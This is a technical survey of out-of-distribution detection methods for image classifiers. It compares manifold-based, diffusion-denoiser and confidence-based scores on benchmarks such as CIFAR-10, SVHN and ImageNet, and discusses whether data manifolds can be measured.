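Razavi, Mehmanchi and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-distribution detection using normalizing flows on the data manifold*, combine density with geometry differently. They train a flow whose latent vector has two parts. The first d coordinates, u, describe a position on the data manifold, and the remaining coordinates, v, describe the departure from it. During training, a penalty pushes the flow to reconstruct each image from u alone. The OOD score is

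S(x) = −log p(u) + c·(reconstruction error),

where c is a positive constant and the error measures how far x lies from the learned manifold.

In their example, most of the data lie near the top of a semicircle of radius 1. A point well above the top projects onto a dense part of the arc, so a detector that used only density along the manifold would accept it, but one that also used reconstruction error would flag it. Two points equally far from the arc have the same reconstruction error, but the one near the sparse end gets a higher total score. Razavi and colleagues consider this reasonable because a larger error is more tolerable where data are common. The density term would also detect the missing arc from the earlier circle example.

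The constant c sets how much weight S gives to distance relative to log-density. If the data scattered around the manifold with standard deviation s in every normal direction, setting c to 1/(2s²) for a squared error would make S the ordinary negative log-density, apart from a constant. Unlike in a standard flow, d and c are the same everywhere, so the model cannot rate simple images as more familiar by treating the surface around them as thinner or lower-dimensional. But a fixed d fits badly if the true dimension varies, and Kamkari and colleagues use that variation. Razavi and colleagues claim an improvement over standard flows only in some cases.

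### Log-density curvature near a thin surface

Several later detectors use the denoiser of a diffusion model. It receives a noisy image x_t = x + σz, where z is standard normal noise, and estimates the clean image x. For an ideal denoiser D,

D(x_t) = x_t + σ²∇log p_t(x_t),

Cov(x | x_t) = σ²[I + σ²H(x_t)].

Here p_t is the density of noisy images, ∇log p_t is the score, and H contains the second derivatives of log p_t, which describe the curvature of the log-density. The left side of the second equation is the posterior covariance, which measures the remaining uncertainty about the clean image given the noisy one.

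In a three-dimensional version of the earlier example, the data lie near a straight line with a standard deviation of 1 along it, and all the scatter around the line comes from noise with σ = 0.1. The second derivative of the log-density is again −100 in each normal direction, and it is −0.99 along the line. The posterior variance is 0 in the normal directions and 0.0099, or almost σ², along the line. Near a thin surface, the curvature of the log-density therefore shows which directions are normal, and the number of posterior variances close to σ² is the LID.

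Manifold curvature also affects these quantities for inputs off the surface. On a circle of radius 1 with the same noise, the denoiser moves a noisy point roughly to the nearest point on the circle. At a distance of 1.1 from the centre, a small sideways step moves that nearest point by 1/1.1 as much, so the posterior variance along the tangent is about 0.9σ². At a distance of 0.9, it is about 1.1σ². At the centre, every point on the circle is equally plausible, and the posterior variance is 50σ² in both directions.

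None of the diffusion detectors below measures manifold curvature directly. SCOPED and EigenScore measure the curvature of the log-density. DiffPath uses the size of the score and its change between noise levels, and DUO combines reconstruction error with the sensitivity of a network's internal features. The LID of Kamkari and colleagues and the distance of Razavi and colleagues describe a manifold, but it is the one the model has learned.

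### DiffPath and SCOPED

DiffPath, from 2024, follows an image along the path from image to noise and records the model's noise prediction ε, which is −σ times the score. Its basic statistics, as Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues give them in *EigenScore* (2025), are

√(Σ_t ‖ε(x_t, t)‖²) and √(Σ_t ‖∂_t ε(x_t, t)‖²).

DiffPath needs ten sequential evaluations. Barkley lists DiffPath's average AUROC as 91.8% over nine pairs of datasets. Each pair has CIFAR-10, SVHN or CelebA as the ID set, and another of these three or CIFAR-100 as the OOD set. Barkley also notes that DiffPath's developers chose its settings by trying them on OOD benchmarks.

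SCOPED, which Barkley introduced in October 2025, reduces the cost to two ordinary evaluations and two derivative computations of similar cost. Its statistic is the squared length of the score divided by the total log-density curvature:

T(x) = ‖∇log p_t(x_t)‖² / (−Tr H(x_t)).

The numerator and denominator of T are equal when averaged over the data. For a normal distribution with variance σ² in m dimensions, T is ‖x‖²/(mσ²), which is close to 1 for typical samples. This makes SCOPED a version of the typicality test.

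There is also a geometric reading. Near a flat d-dimensional surface, the score has length r/σ², where r is the noisy input's distance from the surface, and the total curvature is about (m − d)/σ². The noise alone contributes about (m − d)σ² to r². An image that started at distance r₀ from the surface therefore has

T ≈ 1 + r₀²/[(m − d)σ²].

In this case, SCOPED is a rescaled tangent residual, but only if the diffusion model learned the ID data. In the image experiments, Barkley followed DiffPath and used one model trained on CelebA for every pair of ID and OOD datasets. When CIFAR-10 is ID and SVHN is OOD, T therefore compares both datasets with a distribution of faces. Barkley handles this by fitting a smooth density to the T values of ID images and flagging inputs whose values are rare under that density.

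With two noise levels, SCOPED's average AUROC over the same nine pairs was 89.2%, but its AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 was only 47.7%. Barkley chose the noise levels based on the share of signal left in ID images, without using OOD data. The results depend heavily on this choice. For CIFAR-10 against CelebA with a single noise level, the AUROC was 28.0% at step 200 of the noise schedule and 86.7% at step 300.

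Barkley also multiplies T by the sign of the sum of the score's entries. This sum is the rate at which the log-density changes as every pixel brightens equally, so its sign shows whether the model assigns higher density to a slightly brighter or slightly darker version of the image. At the noise levels of the main experiment, multiplying by this sign raised the AUROC for CelebA against CIFAR-10 from 60.2% to 92.4%, but lowered it for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 from 86.3% to 46.8%. Some of SCOPED's performance therefore comes from this brightness test rather than from the ratio that the theory describes.

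### EigenScore

Shoushtari and colleagues use the largest eigenvalues of the posterior covariance. At each noise level they compute

m_t(x) = λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_K,

usually with K = 3. They standardise this sum using its mean and standard deviation on training images, then add up the results over noise levels. To avoid building the full matrix, they start with random directions v, replace each with [D(x_t + cv) − D(x_t − cv)]/2c for a small c, make the results perpendicular and repeat. These directions converge to the leading eigenvectors. They average over 20 draws of noise, and the whole procedure takes about 7,000 evaluations per image.

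EigenScore averaged 86.9% AUROC over the 12 ordered pairs of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, it reached 88.4%, compared with 55.4% for DiffPath. But Shoushtari and colleagues tuned the noise levels separately for each pair, on validation sets with 500 ID and 500 OOD images. With the same noise levels for every pair, the average fell to 83.4%, and CIFAR-100 against CelebA fell from 70.0% to 44.8%.

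They argue that the posterior covariance is larger for OOD inputs regardless of the datasets, while the order of the score lengths in DiffPath can reverse. An AUROC of 44.8% is already a small reversal, since it is below 50%. The argument also has a gap. Their proposition is that a denoiser trained on other data makes larger errors on a given set of images than one trained on those images. But an OOD detector applies one denoiser to two sets of images, and the OOD images may be easier to denoise.

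Normally distributed training data are a counterexample. The second derivatives of a normal log-density are the same everywhere, so the posterior covariance doesn't depend on the input. An image 100 standard deviations from the mean would get the same expected EigenScore as a typical training image, although its Mahalanobis distance would be huge.

### DUO

*DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) corrects the claim about denoising error by showing that an ideal ID denoiser can have a lower average error on OOD images than on ID images. For such a denoiser, the average OOD error minus the average ID error equals B + M. M measures how much the ID denoiser differs from one trained on the OOD data, and is never negative. B is how much harder the OOD images are to denoise than the ID images when each set has its own ideal denoiser. If the OOD images are much easier, B is negative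 and can outweigh M. With CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as ID and SVHN as OOD, M offset only 18% to 51% of the negative B, so the SVHN images had the lower error.

They also identify a case in which the posterior covariance is still larger for OOD data than for ID data, but the error is not. Suppose the ID data lie on two parallel sheets at heights 1 and −1, and the OOD data lie halfway between them. The table gives the average squared error and posterior variance in the vertical direction.

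| Noise level σ | Error, ID | Error, OOD | Variance, ID | Variance, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

With little noise, the denoising error and posterior variance are both higher for OOD inputs than for ID inputs. With a lot of noise, the denoiser cannot identify which sheet an ID input came from, so it predicts a height near 0, which is right for the OOD inputs. The OOD inputs then have lower error than the ID inputs, but their posterior variance is still slightly higher.

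This depends on the OOD inputs lying between parts of the ID data. An input at height 3 is clearly closer to the upper sheet, so its posterior variance is lower than that of ID inputs, but its reconstruction error is large. Posterior variance and reconstruction error therefore detect different kinds of OOD input, which is a good reason to combine them.

DUO's score is

S(x) = γz_R + (1 − γ)z_J,

where z_R is the standardised reconstruction error and z_J is a standardised sensitivity. To measure sensitivity, Javid and colleagues move the noisy input slightly in 32 random directions and record how the features φ at an intermediate layer respond:

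r_j = [φ(x_t + δv_j) − φ(x_t − δv_j)] / 2δ.

The sensitivity is the sum of the three largest eigenvalues of (1/32)Σ_j r_j r_jᵀ. At the output of an ideal denoiser, the same calculation would give squared eigenvalues of the posterior covariance, up to a scale factor. No such identity holds at an intermediate layer, so the result there depends on the features the network learned. Javid and colleagues prefer intermediate layers because later ones can cancel the signal. In their tests with SVHN as the OOD dataset, sensitivity rose clearly at intermediate layers but barely rose or fell at the output.

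They tune the method without OOD data. They choose the layer whose sensitivity best separates ID images from rotated and flipped copies, and then the three noise levels at which sensitivity varies least among ID images. They also set γ from ID data. Computing the sensitivity takes 192 of the 197 total evaluations (two for each of 32 directions at three noise levels).

Their comparison covers the same 12 pairs as EigenScore's. The table gives AUROC in per cent and lists the in-distribution (ID) set first in each pair. DDPM-OOD (2023) uses only reconstruction error.

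| Detector | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-100, CelebA | SVHN, CelebA | Average of 12 pairs | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM-OOD | 61.8 | 94.4 | 49.6 | 99.6 | 81.7 | 350 |
| DiffPath | 55.4 | 72.9 | 88.7 | 32.8 | 78.4 | 10 |
| SCOPED | 55.3 | 65.8 | 82.1 | 93.2 | 75.6 | about 4 |
| EigenScore | 88.0 | 81.0 | 42.7 | 99.4 | 83.8 | 7,000 |
| DUO | 87.6 | 98.6 | 54.4 | 99.6 | 89.7 | 197 |

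DUO has the highest average and takes 0.28 seconds per image, compared with 9.48 for EigenScore. Its advantage on near-OOD inputs is less certain. On pairs involving CIFAR and Tiny ImageNet, Javid and colleagues report averages of 83.5% for DUO and 79.4% for EigenScore, but Shoushtari and colleagues had reported 84.9% for EigenScore with tuned settings. On CIFAR-100 against CelebA, DUO performs close to chance and DiffPath does much better, perhaps because DiffPath's single model was trained on CelebA.

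The same detector can also score very differently in different papers. On the nine dataset pairs that Barkley tested, SCOPED's average AUROC is 89.2% in Barkley's results and 80.3% in those of Javid and colleagues, while DiffPath's average is 91.8% in Barkley's and 81.3% in theirs. For SVHN against CelebA, DiffPath scores 97.9% in Barkley's table and 32.8% in theirs. Javid and colleagues tested on 500 images from each set, which makes an AUROC uncertain by only about two percentage points. The papers used different diffusion models and resized the images differently, and these choices may determine whether DiffPath's statistics rank OOD images above or below ID ones.

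## The confidence view: flagging inputs on which the classifier is unsure

The diffusion detectors need a second trained model, and some run it thousands of times per image. A confidence detector uses only the numbers the classifier has already computed to choose a label. It stores no training data and adds almost no running time.

Confidence also bears directly on whether a user should trust the label. An unusual photograph of a dog can lie far from the dog photographs in the training data and still get the right label. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* evaluates detectors mainly by AURC and AUGRC, which penalise a detector for accepting inputs that the classifier mislabels.

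### Softmax, maximum logit and energy

A classifier with C classes produces C raw outputs, the logits z₁ to z_C. The softmax function converts them into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_i exp(z_i).

The oldest confidence score is 1 − max p_k, where max p_k is the maximum softmax probability. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed the negative of the largest logit, −max z_k. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) proposed the energy, −log Σ_i exp(z_i), which is close to −max z_k when one logit is much larger than the rest. For all three, a higher score means the input is more likely OOD.

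| Logits | Softmax score | Maximum-logit score | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0, 0) | 0.00009 | −10 | −10.0 |
| (12, 2, 2) | 0.00009 | −12 | −12.0 |
| (10, 10, 10) | 0.67 | −10 | −11.1 |

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Each of the second input's logits is 2 higher than the first's, so both inputs get the same softmax score. The other two scores rank the first input as more likely OOD. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 classifier assigned a probability of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 to a house number from SVHN, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

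It is less clear why the overall level of the logits should reflect familiarity, because the training loss doesn't determine that level. If the first class is correct, the logits (10, 0, 0) and (12, 2, 2) have exactly the same loss, even though their levels differ. Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of the training inputs, and it usually does, as a by-product of widening the gap between the correct logit and the others.

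Liu and colleagues also offer a version that trains the energy directly, penalising ID inputs whose energy is too high and auxiliary outliers whose energy is too low. For CIFAR-10, this reduced the average FPR95 over six OOD sets from 33.0% to 3.3%, but it requires retraining and a large collection of outliers.

Replacing the softmax score with the energy score, without retraining, lowered the average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0% but raised AUROC only from 90.9% to 91.9%. The gain in FPR95 may not carry over to other setups. In the OpenOOD results for CIFAR-10 that Park and colleagues reproduce, energy has a worse FPR95 than softmax (48.2% against 37.2%), and the AUROCs are nearly equal. OpenOOD treats OOD as the positive class when computing FPR95, which may explain part of the reversal.

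### Unsure because the classes are similar

The softmax and energy scores disagree in a different way on the third input in the table. Its logits are all equal, so softmax flags it, but its energy is lower than that of (10, 0, 0). Which score is right depends on why the classifier is undecided.

ImageNet has many classes that look alike, so a classifier may split its probability between two breeds of dog for an ordinary photograph. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the softmax score wrongly flags such images, while the maximum logit does not drop just because several classes fit. On CIFAR-10, where the classes are distinct, the two scores had almost the same AUROC, 90.1% and 90.2%. For a classifier of 365 types of scene, the maximum logit raised the average AUROC from 76.0% to 85.8%. Much of that gain came from artificial images of blobs, where AUROC rose from 72% to 98%. On photographs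 of new types of scene, it rose only from 61% to 64%.

*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proposes LogitGap, a score that again ignores the level of the logits. The paper reports that the average logit is often similar for ID and OOD inputs, but that OOD inputs have flatter logits. LogitGap uses the average gap between the largest logit and the others, which is 10 for both of the first two inputs in the table.

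The paper proves that LogitGap beats a softmax score if one first divides the logits by a temperature above 2(K − 1), where K is the number of classes. For 1,000 classes, the temperature must exceed 1,998. At such temperatures, softmax ranks inputs almost exactly by the average gap that LogitGap uses, so we can infer little from the theorem about softmax at ordinary temperatures.

### Why a network can be confident far from its training data

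Most image classifiers use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, use this to prove that the network's confidence approaches 100% as an input moves away from the origin in almost every direction. The proof requires only that no two logits have the same gradient within a region.

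The proof works because an input that keeps moving in one direction eventually enters a region it never leaves. From there, each logit changes at a constant rate, and the gaps between them grow without limit. Suppose two logits are 2a and a at distance a. The probability of the first class is then 73% at a = 1, 99.3% at a = 5 and 99.995% at a = 10. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 10 only means the input must move ten times as far to reach the same confidence.

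Energy and the maximum logit don't solve this problem. In the example, both scores fall roughly like −2a, so the input looks more familiar the further away it is. They would flag it only if all the logits decreased with distance. A tangent residual can also miss a distant input, but only if the input moves away along the tangent space. The distance to the nearest training point doesn't have this problem.

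In a radial basis function network, by contrast, the logits are sums of bumps centred on the training points. All the logits therefore approach zero far from the data, and the classes become equally probable. This works because the network stores the training points, which confidence detectors avoid doing.

As Hein and colleagues point out, the theorem has limited relevance to images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so an image can only get so far from the training data. In practice, softmax confidence detects out-of-distribution inputs moderately well. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) reports detection scores of 75% to 99% across datasets and networks. It finds that softmax is unreliable in low-dimensional examples, but that deeper networks trained on more complex tasks tend to be less certain outside their training data.

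### What the last layer discards

The last layer computes the logits from the features h as z = Wᵀh + b, where W has one column of weights per class. With 512 features and ten classes, the logits depend on at most ten directions in feature space, and moving h along any of the other 502 doesn't change them. With 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, at least 1,048 directions have no effect on the logits.

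Geometric detectors look for OOD inputs in the normal space of the training data. This space overlaps with the directions the classifier ignores, because directions in which the training data hardly vary are of little use for classification. The two still differ, because the normal space depends on the data and the ignored directions depend on the classifier's weights.

In *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025) divide the features into two parts, one with more influence on the output and one with less. The less influential part separates far-OOD inputs from ID inputs better than the full features do. The reason they give is that training for classification leaves this part largely unaffected. For near-OOD inputs, methods that reshape the features work better on the more influential part, because the other part interferes. Their detector, ActSub,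 combines the two.

### ViM: the residual as an extra logit

The detector in *ViM* combines the two kinds of evidence by adding an imaginary "OOD" class to the classifier. It first shifts the origin of feature space so that the logits no longer need the constant b. It then fits one flat space to the training features, as other PCA-residual detectors do, and measures the length of an input's residual r outside it. The logit of the imaginary class is α‖r‖, and the OOD score is that class's softmax probability:

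S(x) = exp(α‖r‖) / [Σ_i exp(z_i) + exp(α‖r‖)].

The constant α is the average of the largest logit over training images, divided by the average residual length, so the new logit is on the same scale as the old ones. This score ranks inputs in the same order as α‖r‖ − log Σ_i exp(z_i), which is the scaled residual length plus the energy.

Suppose the average largest logit is 10 and the average residual is 2, so α is 5. An input with logits (10, 0, 0) and a residual of 1 has a score of 0.7%. With the same logits and a residual of 3, the score is 99.3%, although the original classifier's output is identical. An input with the average largest logit and the average residual scores about 50%, so the score is not the probability that an input is OOD.

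The following results are for one convolutional ImageNet classifier. The last three columns give AUROC in per cent.

| OOD set | Average residual | Energy | Residual | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 8.16 | 81.1 | 97.7 | 98.9 |
| ImageNet-O | 5.16 | 63.6 | 81.6 | 83.9 |
| OpenImage-O | 5.04 | 84.8 | 80.6 | 91.5 |
| iNaturalist | 4.65 | 84.5 | 76.8 | 89.3 |

The sum does better than either part on all four sets. The residual works best on Textures, where OOD images lie furthest from the flat space, and worst on iNaturalist, where they lie closest. On iNaturalist, a score that compares the predicted probabilities with those typical of each class reached 93.0%, ahead of ViM. ImageNet-O makes energy look somewhat weaker than it is, because its creators selected images that fool OOD detectors.

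The residual adds less when the classifier is already good at detection. For a vision transformer pretrained on a larger set of images, the average AUROC was 94.9% for energy and 96.2% for ViM. ViM also uses a single flat space, so it has the problems of that approach, including its failure to detect inputs that lie in the gaps between classes.

### Fold: loss curvature as an OOD score

Two detectors from 2026 apply the language of geometry to the model rather than the data. Fold, by Park and colleagues, starts from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the network's parameters. The Hessian's largest eigenvalue is the loss curvature in the sharpest direction, and its trace is the sum of the curvature over all directions. Park and colleagues estimated both for networks trained on four ID sets, without building the full matrix. The table gives the largest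 eigenvalue on OOD inputs as a multiple of its value on ID inputs.

| ID set | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6.1 | 16.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.2 | 7.4 |
| ImageNet-200 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| ImageNet-1K | 1.7 | 2.8 |

Loss curvature is higher on OOD inputs than on ID inputs in every case, but how much it increases from near-OOD to far-OOD depends on the measure. On CIFAR-100, the trace is 2.4 times its ID value for near-OOD inputs and 2.5 times for far-OOD inputs.

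Parameter curvature takes too much computation for routine use. *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reduced the cost by keeping only the leading eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a related matrix. Fold avoids the parameters altogether. It takes the second derivatives of log Σ_i exp(z_i), the negative of the energy, with respect to the features. Because the last layer is linear, their trace has a simple form:

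S(x) = Σ_k p_k‖w_k‖² − ‖Σ_k p_k w_k‖²,

where w_k is the column of W for class k. This is the variance of the class weight vectors under the predicted probabilities. It is near zero when the classifier is sure of one class, and large when the probability is spread over classes with very different weights.

Suppose the classifier gives two classes a probability of 50% each, and their weight vectors have length 1. If the vectors are 90° apart, as they might be for a dog and a truck, the score is 0.5. If they are 20° apart, as for two breeds of dog, it is 0.03. Fold therefore reduces the problem that Hendrycks and colleagues found with similar classes. Consistent with this, using the weights rather than taking second derivatives at the logits raised AUROC from 86.4% to 88.7% on ImageNet-200 and made no real difference on CIFAR-10.

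Apart from the fixed weights, the formula uses only the softmax probabilities, so Fold is a confidence score. It cannot separate (10, 0, 0) from (12, 2, 2) either. Fold's one addition is to first divide h by ‖h‖^α, where α lies between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to ViM's constant. This keeps long feature vectors from producing extreme confidence.

Much of Fold's performance comes from this normalisation, which also helps the plain softmax score. The table gives AUROC in per cent, and the normalised columns show the better result of partial and full normalisation.

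| Score | CIFAR-10, raw | CIFAR-10, normalised | ImageNet-200, raw | ImageNet-200, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 89.83 | 92.01 | 87.41 | 88.31 |
| Fold | 89.72 | 92.46 | 87.81 | 88.65 |

With normalisation, curvature adds less than half a percentage point to softmax. The results also depend heavily on α. Full normalisation (α = 1) is best on CIFAR-10 but lowers Fold's AUROC to 62.2% on ImageNet-200.

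Over the four ID sets, Fold averages 87.2% AUROC, compared with 86.2% for the nearest-neighbour distance, and takes about as long as an ordinary classification. Park and colleagues' headline gain of 1.63 points comes from combining Fold with ReAct, a method that clips unusually large features. They also offer a way to choose α without OOD data, which is to remove the correct class's logit from ID images to imitate unknown classes, then pick the α that best separates these from the originals. Tuned this way, Fold averages 86.2%, the same as the nearest-neighbour distance.

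Park and colleagues prove that the expected score is higher for OOD inputs in a simplified case with two normally distributed classes. The proof assumes that OOD inputs lie, on average, no further than ID inputs along the direction that separates the classes, which in effect assumes that the classifier is less confident on them. If the OOD inputs lay three times as far out as the ID inputs in that direction, the classifier would be more confident on them and the loss curvature would be lower, which is the failure that Hein and colleagues describe.

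### Fisher-Rao sensitivity

Nguyen, Bertrand and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-Rao Sensitivity for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Neural Networks*, use the trace of the Fisher information matrix to measure how much a network's predicted probabilities change when its parameters change slightly. They find that the trace is higher for OOD inputs. They also show that it connects two familiar signals, the length of the feature vector and the uncertainty of the output.

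For the weights of the last layer, one can derive the connection in a few steps. If y is the label, the gradient of log p_y with respect to W is the feature vector h multiplied by the difference between a vector with a 1 for class y and the vector of probabilities. Averaging the squared length of this gradient over labels drawn from the predicted probabilities gives

Tr F = ‖h‖²·(1 − Σ_k p_k²).

The second factor is 0 when the classifier is certain and largest when all classes are equally probable. But OOD inputs often have shorter feature vectors than ID inputs, which can make their trace smaller even when the classifier is less certain about them. For example, an ID input with length 10 and probabilities of 90% and 10% has a trace of 18, while an OOD input with length 5 and probabilities of 60% and 40% has a trace of 12.

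*On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (2021) introduced GradNorm, a score that is higher for ID inputs. It uses the gradient of the divergence between the predicted probabilities and a uniform distribution. For the last layer, the squared length of that gradient is ‖h‖²(Σ_k p_k² − 1/C). Like the Fisher trace, this grows with feature length, but it also grows with confidence, whereas the Fisher trace grows with uncertainty. Long features and high confidence therefore both raise the GradNorm score, which indicates an ID input.

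*How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* (2022) concludes that GradNorm works only because it combines information from the features and the output, and derives better detectors from the same information without using gradients. The criticism also applies to the last-layer Fisher trace, since one can compute it from the features h and the output p alone.

Nguyen and colleagues analyse the limitations of multiplying the two signals and switch to adding them. They justify the sum by treating the signals as coordinates on a product of manifolds, and they describe the detector as competitive. ViM also adds its two signals, the residual and the energy, so a weak signal doesn't cancel a strong one.

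*IGEOOD* (Gomes, Alberge and colleagues, 2022) introduced an earlier detector that uses Fisher-Rao geometry to measure distance instead of sensitivity. In its simplest form, the detector sums the distances 2·arccos(Σ_k √(p_k q_k)) between the predicted probabilities p and each class's typical prediction q.

### Model geometry and data geometry

Fold and the tangent-space detectors with a curvature correction both use second derivatives, but Fold uses them to describe the energy, while the tangent-space detectors use them to describe the data manifold. Fisher-Rao sensitivity, like manifold geometry, measures lengths on a curved surface, but each point on its surface is a probability distribution over labels, and moving along the surface means changing the network's parameters. Neither Fold nor Fisher-Rao sensitivity estimates a tangent space of the training data by itself.

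Suppose the training features lie along the first of two axes, all the class weights point along that axis, and an input moves from (10, 0) to (10, 5). Its tangent residual rises from 0 to 5, but the logits don't change, so neither do the softmax, energy and Fold scores (without normalisation). The last-layer Fisher trace rises by 25%, because the squared length of the feature vector goes from 100 to 125. But a step along the training data to (11.2, 0) lengthens the vector by about the same amount, so we can't tell from feature length alone whether the input has left the manifold.

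## Can tangent spaces and curvature be measured from real data?

Geometric detectors assume that the data lie near a smooth surface and that the samples are dense enough to estimate its tangent spaces and curvature. The second assumption can fail even where the first holds.

### Testing whether there is a surface

*Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan, 2013) turns the manifold hypothesis into a yes-or-no question. The user chooses a dimension d, maximum volume V, minimum reach τ and tolerance ε. The test checks whether some smooth surface within these limits has an average squared distance of at most about ε from the data. The limits on volume and reach are essential because a long and tangled enough curve can pass close to every point of any dataset.

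The test's answer is accurate only up to a constant C that depends on d. "Yes" means a surface exists with volume at most CV, reach at least τ/C and average squared distance at most Cε. "No" means no surface exists with volume at most V/C, reach at least Cτ and average squared distance at most ε/C. For some datasets both statements are true, and the test may give either answer.

For data scaled to fit in a ball of radius 1, the required number of samples is of the order of

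n = [N ln⁴(N/ε) + ln(1/δ)] / ε², with N = V·[τ^(−d) + (ετ)^(−d/2)],

where δ is the acceptable probability of a wrong answer. The dimension of the surrounding space doesn't appear, so the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR image are no obstacle in themselves. The dimension of the surface is. With V = 4, τ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, and ignoring constants, the formula gives about 10¹¹ samples for a two-dimensional surface and 10²² for a ten-dimensional one. The number of computing steps then grows exponentially with n. The result is a proof that the hypothesis is testable in principle, and no one could run the test on CIFAR-10. *Heuristic Framework for Multi-Scale Testing of the Multi-Manifold Hypothesis* (2018) describes a more practical method, which splits the data repeatedly and fits flat patches to the pieces at each scale. It also allows for several manifolds instead of one.

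### Image data look like several surfaces

Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) argue in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* that each class of images lies on its own surface, disconnected from the others, and that these surfaces have different dimensions. For example, one can gradually deform any handwritten 2 into any other 2 by passing only through 2s, but deforming a 2 into an 8 would probably produce images that are neither.

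They test for disconnected surfaces using generative models. They prove that a model that turns random noise into images with a continuous function, as many do, can only produce a connected set of images. If the real data are disconnected, a single model must also generate images in the gaps, so a separate model for each class should do better. The table shows their results for one type of model, measured by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images (lower is better). All three set-ups had the same computing budget.

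| Dataset | One model | One model per class | One model per random group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 19.1 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| FashionMNIST | 51.2 | 36.8 | 61.1 |
| SVHN | 89.8 | 83.7 | 77.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 146.7 | 133.3 | 154.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 145.0 | 209.9 | 146.5 |

The random groups control for the extra parameters of having several models. On MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, splitting by class helped and splitting at random hurt, as the hypothesis predicts. The SVHN results don't support the hypothesis, since the random split did better than the split by class, though they varied a lot between runs. On CIFAR-100, splitting by class did much worse, which Brown and colleagues attribute to having too few images per class. Splitting that dataset into clusters instead gave 134.3. If a few rare images connected two classes, the results would probably be similar to those from a true gap, so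 the experiment can't distinguish the two cases.

They compared dimensions using the distances from each image to its nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the number of points within a distance r grows like r^d. If the 20th neighbour is twice as far away as the 5th, doubling the distance captures four times as many points, so d is about 2. If d were 30, the 20th neighbour would be only 5% further away than the 5th. The estimates varied widely between classes in every dataset except SVHN, and they changed little with the number of neighbours used. The method underestimates dimension when data are scarce, which could affect the ImageNet figures.

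*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) cites these results as support for the union-of-manifolds hypothesis. But the results concern pixels, and most OOD detectors use a network's features. A network can separate classes that overlap in pixel space, and it can fold a simple surface into a complicated one.

*The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (Koulakis and Seibold, 2026) provides some evidence of folding. They followed surfaces of simple images through the layers of an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short vector and then reconstructs it. In deeper layers the curvature rose, the reach fell, and the surfaces came close to crossing themselves. A surface has no single tangent space where it crosses itself. The study used only one kind of network, trained on images with only three or four factors of variation, so the features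 of an image classifier may behave differently.

### What a detector loses in each case

If the data fill the space evenly in all directions, local PCA still returns d directions, but they are arbitrary. With 512 features and d = 30, the residual of an ID input then contains about 94% of its squared offset from its neighbours. The detector therefore works much like an ordinary nearest-neighbour detector with extra computation, rather than measuring distance from a surface.

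Training data may lie on several separate surfaces of the same dimension. This harms a local detector less than one that fits a single flat space to all classes, as long as an input's neighbours all come from one surface.

No single d is correct when classes lie on surfaces of different dimensions. Suppose one class varies equally in 20 directions and another in 10, and the detector uses d = 15 for both. In the 20-dimensional class, the detector treats five directions of real variation as normal to the surface, so the residual of a typical ID input is half the length of its offset (√(5/20)). In the 10-dimensional class, it ignores five of the 502 normal directions and so misses only about 1% of the squared length of a random departure. Choosing d too large is therefore often less harmful than choosing it too small, unless the OOD inputs depart in the ignored directions. Using a separate d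 for each class avoids the problem if each class has enough data to estimate it.

Near a place where two sheets of the data cross or almost touch, an input's neighbours come from both sheets. The flat space fitted to those neighbours then mixes the directions of the two sheets, and can include directions perpendicular to the sheet the input belongs to.

### Choosing a neighbourhood for tangents

Even on a single smooth surface, tangent estimates suffer from noise in small neighbourhoods and from curvature in large ones.

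The simplest estimate of a tangent is the line through two nearby points. Suppose two points lie on a circle of radius 1, and noise moves one of them outwards by 0.01 and the other inwards by 0.01. The table gives the angle between the line through the moved points and the true tangent at the first point.

| Spacing along the circle | Tilt from curvature | Tilt from noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.4° | 21.8° |
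| 0.2 | 5.7° | 5.7° |
| 0.8 | 22.9° | 1.4° |

The best spacing here is about 0.2, but finding it requires knowing both the radius and the noise level. Local PCA averages over many neighbours, which reduces both errors but doesn't remove the trade-off. Kohli, Robertson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust Tangent Space Estimation via Laplacian Eigenvector Gradient Orthogonalization* that curvature, reach and noise level are usually unknown, so methods that adapt the neighbourhood to them are hard to use in practice.

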